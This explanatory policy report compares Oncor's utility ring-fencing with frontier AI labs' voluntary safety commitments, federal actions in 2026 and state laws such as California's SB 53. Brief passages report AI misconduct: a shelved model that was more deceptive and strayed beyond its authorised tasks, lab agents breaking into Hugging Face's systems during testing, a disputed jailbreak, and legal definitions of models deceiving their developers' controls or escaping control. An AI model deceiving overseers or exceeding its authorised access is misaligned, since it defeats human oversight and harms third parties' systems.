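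Only Oncor's board could set its dividends. A majority of Oncor's directors had to be independent of the parent, the buyout investors and any bank that had underwritten the deal's debt and not yet sold its share. Through 2012, Oncor could not pay out more than its net income. It could not lend to its parent, borrow from it, share a credit line with it or pledge assets for anyone else. A new holding company stood between Oncor and its parent, and Oncor kept its own books and headquarters. The group also had to tell its lenders that Oncor was separate and try to get them to promise not to force Oncor into bankruptcy.

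The buyers also agreed not to seek or support legislation that would undo these terms. Few settlements include such a promise, even though a legislature can override a commission.

The plan included a minority investor from the start, which the application described as a way to support the ring fence. The commission required any such investor to be independent of the parent and of KKR, TPG and Goldman Sachs. Texas Transmission came to own 19.75 percent of Oncor, with power to veto dividends and, in some circumstances, budgets. An independent director has a duty to protect the utility, while an investor with its own money in the company has a financial reason to object when the majority owner tries to weaken the utility.

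### The parent goes bankrupt

The parent's power plants lost money as gas prices fell, this time because of shale drilling. The parent still had to service the buyout debt, and it leaned increasingly on Oncor for cash and as collateral for more borrowing. Moody's lowered its outlook to negative and saw the ring fence "beginning to show signs of pressure", according to Voice Media Group's *Will the Firewall Protecting Oncor From Its Basketcase Parent Company Keep It From Getting Burned?* The commitments protected Oncor's assets but did not stop the parent from borrowing against the dividends it expected from Oncor.

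On April 29, 2014, Energy Future Holdings filed for bankruptcy along with most of its subsidiaries. Oncor did not file, but the case affected it as a creditor. The law barred it from suing its affiliates over old debts, and the bankruptcy court had to approve payment of the delivery fees they owed, according to Oncor's *EFH Bankruptcy Proceedings*. Oncor otherwise operated normally. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2017) found that it made $6 billion to $7 billion of capital investments over five years and paid the shareholders' portion from its own retained earnings.

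By then, several of the 2007 commitments had lapsed. The cap on dividends and the penalties for poor service both expired at the end of 2012, sixteen months before the bankruptcy. The terms with no end date, most importantly the independent board and its control of dividends, were still in force.

### What four bidders would accept

The creditors' best prospect of repayment was to sell the parent's 80 percent of Oncor. Any buyer needed the commission's approval and had to decide whether it would accept owning most of a company it did not control. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram noted that the bankrupt parent had only two of the eleven seats on Oncor's board.

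| Bidder | What it wanted | Position on the protections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt Consolidated and some creditors, 2015–16 | To split Oncor in two and save tax | Asked the commission to reverse the conditions it had attached | Approved with conditions; deal ended |
| NextEra Energy, 2016–17 | Full ownership and a shared credit profile | Would not close unless two key protections went | Refused |
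| Berkshire Hathaway Energy, 2017 | 80 percent for $9 billion | Accepted ring-fencing and 47 commitments | Lost to a higher bid |
| Sempra Energy, 2017–18 | 80 percent for $9.45 billion | Accepted ring-fencing, with stricter limits on debt | Approved |

Hunt's plan would have put the power lines in one company and Oncor's staff and operations in another that leased them. The aim was to use a real estate investment trust, which pays little corporate tax. The tax savings would have been worth roughly $250 million a year, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas postponed deciding whether customers would get a share, The Texas Tribune reported. In March 2016 the commission approved the deal on conditions. As long as the new owners' companies above Oncor carried any material debt, a majority of the disinterested directors would have to approve each dividend. The buyers also had to promise that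 the split would not raise rates, according to the commission. Hunt said it would have to take the terms back to its investors. In May it asked the commission to vacate the order, and the commission refused to rehear the case (Mondaq).

NextEra, the owner of Florida Power & Light, was a much stronger company, and its objection was narrower. It wanted to link Oncor's credit rating to its own, which required control of Oncor's finances. It therefore asked the commission to lift the limits on its power to appoint and dismiss directors, except for three disinterested ones, and to remove the minority investors' veto. It planned to buy out the minority investors anyway. NextEra told the commission it could not close the purchase if either protection stayed.

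The commission rejected the deal in April 2017. NextEra's total debt would have reached about $45 billion, and Oncor would have had to support about 15 percent of it. The only customer benefit NextEra quantified was a bill credit of at most $3.2 million a year for four years, or about a dollar a year for each of Oncor's roughly 3 million customers. The commission acknowledged that NextEra had run its Florida utility well, but concluded that the added risk was unacceptable without an independent majority on the board and the directors' power to block dividends.

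The ring-fencing rules had already kept Oncor out of one bankruptcy, although NextEra could reasonably say that they were unnecessary with a financially sound owner and that other Texas utilities operated without them. The commission could also refuse more easily because the existing rules stayed in force and Oncor was working normally. A regulator whose utility was failing would have found it much harder to turn away a rich buyer.

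NextEra then tried to buy only the minority stake. The commission dismissed that application because Oncor was not an applicant. The merger agreement had promised NextEra a $275 million termination fee, which the bankruptcy court approved in 2016. About a year later the court decided it had made a mistake and disallowed the fee if the deal ended because the commission declined to approve it. The Third Circuit upheld the change in *In re Energy Future Holdings* (2018). Under the original terms, the bankrupt company's creditors would have borne the fee after the regulator's refusal.

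### What the buyers paid to keep the fence

A week after the commission refused for the last time to rehear NextEra's case, Oncor's parent signed with Berkshire, which took the opposite approach from NextEra. Berkshire Hathaway Energy (2017) announced that commission staff, cities and industrial customers supported its 47 commitments. Berkshire also declined to raise its $9 billion offer. On August 15, Sempra made a higher bid with a plan that largely copied the structure of Berkshire's, and the parent switched to Sempra six days later.

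NextEra had planned to put $9.8 billion into the same 80 percent, so Sempra's price was less than 4 percent lower. The offers differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the fence did little to reduce what the creditors could get for Oncor, whose steady regulated earnings were valuable even to an owner that could not control it.

Every party to the Sempra case eventually signed the settlement. Under the order of the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2018), Oncor has thirteen directors. Seven must be disinterested, with no material ties to Sempra in the previous ten years, and Sempra names two. A majority of the disinterested directors can stop a dividend. If any of the three main rating agencies rates Oncor's secured debt below BBB, Oncor must stop paying dividends until the commission allows them again.

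The order also closes the gap that the first owners had used by requiring Sempra to eliminate all debt at the two holding companies above Oncor and keep it at zero. Neither Sempra nor its affiliates may pledge Oncor's stock, or take on new debt that depends disproportionately on Oncor's revenue, without the commission's approval.

Sempra got some control in return. Its two directors must both agree before Oncor appoints or removes its chief executive or chief financial officer. Oncor also needs Sempra's written consent for major transactions outside its ordinary business and for a bankruptcy filing.

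The commission can enforce the order by seeking a court order, bringing a contempt action or imposing penalties. No sale could close without its approval, and it wrote new terms for the new owner, so it did not have to rely on the 2007 commitments surviving the change of owner. Without that approval requirement, a successor clause in a contract would have had to bind the new owner.

Oncor is a favorable case for ring-fencing. It is a monopoly with regulated prices and stayed profitable throughout, so the rules only had to keep its money away from its owners. They would not have helped if Oncor's own business had collapsed as the pipelines' did.

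The ring-fence can also be removed if the commission agrees. The Texas Lawbook reported that Debra Reed, then Sempra's chief executive, hoped good stewardship would eventually persuade regulators to remove it, though she said Sempra could live with it for the long term. For the first five years, Sempra had to pay up to $300,000 for the commission's consultants whenever it sought to change the order. That requirement ended in March 2023.

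## Frontier labs' voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

Seven AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Unlike Oncor's buyers, whose purchase a commission could block, they needed no government approval. The frontier labs have since signed two more sets of promises to governments. They have also published safety frameworks, in which each lab sets out how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if they reach set thresholds, and have rewritten those frameworks several times.

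### The 2023 promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven companies to make the commitments in the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised security testing before release, carried out partly by "independent experts". They also promised to share information about risks, to reward outsiders who reported flaws and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model.

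The White House commitments of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover a new model slightly less capable than the leading ones. They were meant to last only until regulations covered the same issues. No one was assigned to check whether the companies complied.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to assess from outside whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched what the companies had published about themselves up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the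 indicator described.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 73% to 83% | OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%) |
| 50% to 67% | Amazon and Meta (67%), IBM (53%), Nvidia and Salesforce (50%) |
| 37% to 43% | Cohere (43%); Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (37%) |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53 percent. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the most advanced developers.

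Results varied more by commitment than by company. Labeling AI-made audio and images scored 92 percent, but half of the companies made no such content and mostly earned their points automatically. Among the eight that did, the average was 84 percent. Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws scored 34 percent, and half the companies got nothing. Protecting model weights came last at 17 percent, with eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent for this commitment, but its company scores work out to 17.)

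All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every risk the commitments listed, and only they had agreements that let the US government examine their models directly.

A company with a low score may have kept its commitments without disclosing how. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a lab with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The researchers also scored generously where the wording was vague. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 percent of the pairings, and much of their disagreement came from the wording of the commitments.

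The study can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior, because what they would have done otherwise is unknown. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored well because their business already fitted the commitments. Their main recommendation, which would take little effort, is that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did about each promise.

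### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below those thresholds.

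This promise was stronger than any in the 2023 text, and it had a deadline. By early 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. One of them, xAI, had published only a draft, which it promised to finish within three months. It published the final version that August, more than three months late, and faced no penalty.

Google had a framework on time, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was honoring them. The promises did not specify when a lab had to publish its test results, and no one had authority to settle the dispute.

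The companies also set their own thresholds, so the promise to stop was only as strict as the framework each company wrote.

### How the labs rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to nuclear-style inspection. He judged the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest in design but included them because they are "the actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable systems.

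The table lists the main changes to the three frameworks between 2024 and early 2026.

| Lab and date | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Could relax its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rogue state | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones | Looser |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security for its riskier models had to cover theft by insiders | Excludes "sophisticated insiders" | Looser |
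| Anthropic, February 2026 | Would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind | Would delay if it considered itself the leader in AI and the risk of catastrophe significant | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | Can deploy a high-capability model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Looser |
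| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk | Does not track it | Narrower |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No clause about rivals | "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Aimed to put the whole framework into effect by early 2025 | Some protections are "recommendations for the industry collectively" | Looser |
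| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Reviewed the case for a model's safety before launching it to the public | Does the same before large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research | Tighter |

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it removed the requirement to stop developing models from its policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases. Outsiders therefore learn more than before.

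In May 2025 Anthropic made a smaller change, narrowing the security rule eight days before first applying it to a model, Claude Opus 4. A rule puts very little pressure on a company that can soften it just before having to meet it.

OpenAI could argue that its new deployment rule is less of a retreat than it looks, because the 2023 score already took safeguards into account, so the company could always make a risky model releasable by adding protections. But the old test required a grade of "medium", which had a written definition, while the new one, "sufficiently minimize", leaves the decision to the judgment of OpenAI's safety advisers and executives. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risks through its usage rules, such as its limits on political campaigning, rather than through the framework.

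Google DeepMind strengthened some of its commitments and weakened others. In September 2025 it also added a threshold for models capable of harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had dropped a similar category. The internal-use rule matters because a lab can run a powerful model on its own systems for months before releasing it.

### Clauses about rivals

By April 2025 all three labs had a clause that let them relax their commitments if other developers did not match them. Google DeepMind argued that safety is a "global public good", so some precautions achieve little unless every leading developer takes them. This argument has some merit, because if one careful lab stops while three careless ones continue, the world may get equally dangerous models and lose the careful lab's influence over them.

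Competition is the pressure most likely to make a lab break its safety commitments, and rival clauses let the lab use it as an excuse. Gas pipelines made a similar argument when their market collapsed in the 1980s, but courts mostly held that they had accepted the market's risk, whereas a lab with a rival clause has declined that risk from the start.

The clauses can also trigger one another. Suppose three labs each promise to keep strong safeguards unless a rival releases a dangerous model without them. One lab releases such a model, perhaps because it misjudged the danger. The other two may then lower their safeguards, which gives the first lab less reason to fix its mistake. None of the clauses requires anyone to restore the old standard afterward.

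OpenAI's rival clause has the most conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Those conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If an outside body decided instead, the clause would be much more like the price-adjustment terms in ordinary commercial contracts.

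The clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control and made no exception for what rivals did.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", for use over four years. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research.

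Both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received close to a fifth of the computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

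OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power was loose in two ways. The percentage applied only to the computing power secured by July 2023. If a lab had secured 100 units by then and 1,000 by 2027, it would still owe the team only 20. The promise also had no schedule, so OpenAI could say at any point before mid-2027 that the rest was still to come. A minimum-take contract would have set an amount for each month. Even then, someone outside the team's management would have needed the right to demand it, because the team's two leaders, who were the most likely to insist, had resigned within a year.

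### The model OpenAI held back

Voluntary standards sometimes lead a company to withhold a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. It was also reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

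This is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a launch. It is weaker evidence about what a lab does without outside scrutiny, because OpenAI was then under more scrutiny than any other lab. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on security tasks. The day after news of the shelved model, *The New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed staff warnings months before the hacking began. Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

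The company reportedly ignored its safety staff once and listened to them once in the same year. Its rules may have been similar both times, but it had much more to lose by ignoring the staff the second time.

### Could a broken promise become negligence?

Voluntary promises can also matter in negligence suits, which people can bring against a company without having a contract with it. The victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused the harm. Courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable. If most labs test before release whether their models can help people make biological weapons, a victim could cite a lab's failure to do so as evidence that it was careless.

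A company that follows its industry's agreed standards can still be liable if those standards are too low. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

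The labs' own record weakens the argument. A plaintiff would struggle to prove that testing for every listed risk is common practice when only two of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had done it. Courts usually treat a company's own rulebook as evidence rather than as the legal standard itself, partly because the alternative would punish companies for writing strict rules. A lab's lawyers may recommend vague promises for the same reason. When several labs loosen their frameworks together, they lower the standard that a court would later hold them to.

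Negligence law also applies after the damage is done. The harms that safety frameworks mainly address, such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help, could cause losses far greater than any lab could pay.

No court has yet ruled on the theory against a frontier lab. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, but that suit relies on a California computer fraud statute, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball adds that Anthropic's stock offering documents warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Some states have gone further than negligence law by requiring labs to follow the frameworks they publish.

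### Washington steps in, then steps back

In 2026, the federal government alternated between voluntary arrangements and sudden coercion. President Trump's executive order of June 2 was titled *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, according to ETO's policy digest *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026). It invited labs to give national security agencies up to 30 days with their most cyber-capable models before release. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

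Less than two weeks later, and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government forced the company to disable both models over a disputed jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. The government used export controls, citing national security. Anthropic called the action disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The directive was aimed at use by foreign nationals (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*), but Anthropic switched the models off for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). It probably had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

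This order stopped a lab against its will faster than any other measure in this section, but it did not enforce any promise Anthropic had made. A utility customer can find out from its tariff what will get it disconnected, but neither Anthropic nor its competitors had a published rule they could use to predict this order or what would trigger another.

The administration then wrote a review framework, which it kept private. On August 4 it presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes its contents based on accounts from people familiar with it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. A developer may submit a nearly finished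 model for up to 30 days, during which the government keeps it in a high-security environment and the company's own staff may have only limited access to it.

That last feature could be valuable because it covers the internal use of unreleased models, which most public rules do not. But the framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

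Supporters and skeptics of regulation both objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook that only tech companies can read "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute feared a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in secret. Both complaints follow from the secrecy. Unless the rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether a company has complied, and small labs can't tell whether the rules favor their larger rivals.

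### The "morally binding" Accord

On September 29 the president hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six of the companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among the six.

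President Trump called the frontier AI safety agreement he signed with tech companies "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Like the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, it had no announced means of enforcement. Its four "layers of controls and audits" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026) had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed on a schedule with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) listed the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

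| What the Accord requires | Deadline set on December 3 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
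| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that tests whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the teams and receives the auditors' reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The 2023 commitments already included outside testing. The Accord usefully adds an internal team with a defined job and a committee of directors who will receive bad news in writing. Directors will then find it hard to claim they never knew, which could matter in a later lawsuit.

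Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. Desai (2026) writes in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter rules, but her examples are plausible. A lab could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the auditor never examines the main risk. Two labs could then meet the same commitment with audits of very different value. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly asks whether Anthropic's arrangements for letting outsiders evaluate its models will amount to meaningful oversight.

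Companies pay for their financial audits too, so payment by the client does not by itself make an audit unreliable. But US law requires a listed company's independent directors to appoint the auditor, bars the auditor from doing much other work for the same client, and subjects audit firms to inspection by a public board. Texas used a simpler method when it made Sempra help pay for the commission's own consultants. The six labs could likewise pay for auditors that the government selects, without waiting for Congress.

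A company that misses a deadline faces no automatic consequence. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the Accord "nonbinding", and Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary even with dates attached. The task force adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, but the labs' promises do not let it fine them. It can publicize a failure or ask the president to act. The June export order showed that the government can hurt a lab when it wants to, so a company may hesitate to embarrass the White House. That threat depends on who is president and how he feels about the company.

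Supporters see the Accord as an early stage. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step toward an industry standard, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it a start. The Accord's text mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for Congress to turn the four layers into legal duties. According to Duball, the president still opposes federal legislation.

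Under the schedule, anyone will at least be able to check whether each of the six companies has named an outside auditor by New Year's Day. That is more than the public could learn from the 2023 commitments in two years.

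## State laws that hold labs to their own safety frameworks

No general American law requires a frontier lab to follow its own safety framework. Until 2026 the nearest remedy was consumer protection law, which penalizes companies for misleading people about what they do. California now requires the largest labs to follow the frameworks they publish. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027 or later.

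### Lies and changed minds

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. California's allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misleading message separately.

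Claims about the past or present are the easiest to pursue. If a lab announces that outside experts tested a model for biological risks, and no such tests took place, the statement was false when the lab made it. The FTC would still have to persuade a court that the claim mattered to customers, which is not obvious when the danger is mostly to people who have never used the model.

Promises about the future are much harder to challenge as deceptive. Suppose a lab writes in 2024 that it will pause development if its safeguards fall behind, then deletes the sentence in 2026. The 2024 statement was deceptive only if the lab did not intend to keep it or had no reasonable basis for thinking it could. The evidence would be inside the company, and the lab would answer that it had been sincere until its market changed. The case against it would be stronger if it had quietly stopped following the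 policy before changing the text, or kept advertising the policy afterward.

The FTC has occasionally acted when a company withdrew a promise. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. Unlike those customers, who gave Gateway their data in reliance on its promise, the people a safety framework protects have usually given the lab nothing.

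A company's first deception case also rarely leads to a fine. The FTC usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, against the conduct and can seek civil penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy claims in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

### What California's SB 53 requires

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of leading labs and a way to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability the state can enforce.

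The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two tests for who must comply. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Because the computing test does not measure what a model can do, a lab that learned to train more efficiently could build a very capable model that the law does not cover. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

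A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework covers catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition includes only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

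The developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. But the law "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a California State Assembly analysis. A lab could satisfy this part of the law by describing a lax approach to all ten topics.

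Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. When a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That period appears to run from the change itself, so a lab could apply a looser rule for a month before publishing it.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

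Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition has four parts:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
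- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The law also protects employees who work on these risks. A lab may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a violation of the act or a serious danger to the public. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

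Under California's SB 53, employees can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking a framework, misleading the public about it or failing to report an incident. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The law does not define what counts as one violation, and its penalty provision does not authorize stopping a release. To seek a court order, the attorney general could argue that breaking SB 53 is also unlawful competition, for which California judges can issue injunctions, but a court would first have to accept that argument.

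### Braithwaite's idea, without the approval step

In 1982 the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation." Each firm would write its own safety rules, because it knows its operations better than any inspector, and the state would punish violations. A regulator would have to approve the rules before they took effect, or send them back for strengthening. The firm's compliance director would have to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the compliance staff.

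American coal mine regulation works roughly this way. An operator writes a plan for keeping the mine's roof from collapsing, a federal agency must approve it, and violating the approved plan is an offense, like violating any other mine safety standard. The operator can't loosen the plan before digging somewhere dangerous unless the agency agrees.

SB 53 includes two parts of Braithwaite's scheme, rules that companies write for themselves and state penalties for breaking them, but it does not require the state to approve the rules. Its whistleblower rules allow employees to report a breach but do not require anyone to do so.

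Supporters give several reasons for not requiring the state to approve frameworks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his 2024 veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the labs hold much of the technical expertise and that AI changes quickly. Fixed standards could soon be wrong, but waiting could leave the public exposed, so SB 53 mainly collects evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. In addition, a state agency asked to approve frameworks in 2026 would have had few staff able to judge them. These are good reasons to start with disclosure, but this approach lets each company decide how strict its own rules are.

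### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

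The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for each later one from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the policy institute CSIS, reports that the signed text also dropped a requirement to use outside evaluators, which had met fierce opposition. California's bill also briefly included such a requirement, but it was removed before passage.

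Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, making the state the first in the country to require yearly independent audits (Dougherty, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for registration; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Safety incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
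| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The whistleblower row is based on CSIS, and the other rows are based on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, so a lab covered by one will almost certainly be covered by the others if it operates in those states.

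The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supplies some of the detail that the White House Accord lacks. Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety and may see unredacted versions of everything the lab has published under the act. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation and assess whether the staff in charge of compliance have real authority. The lab then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

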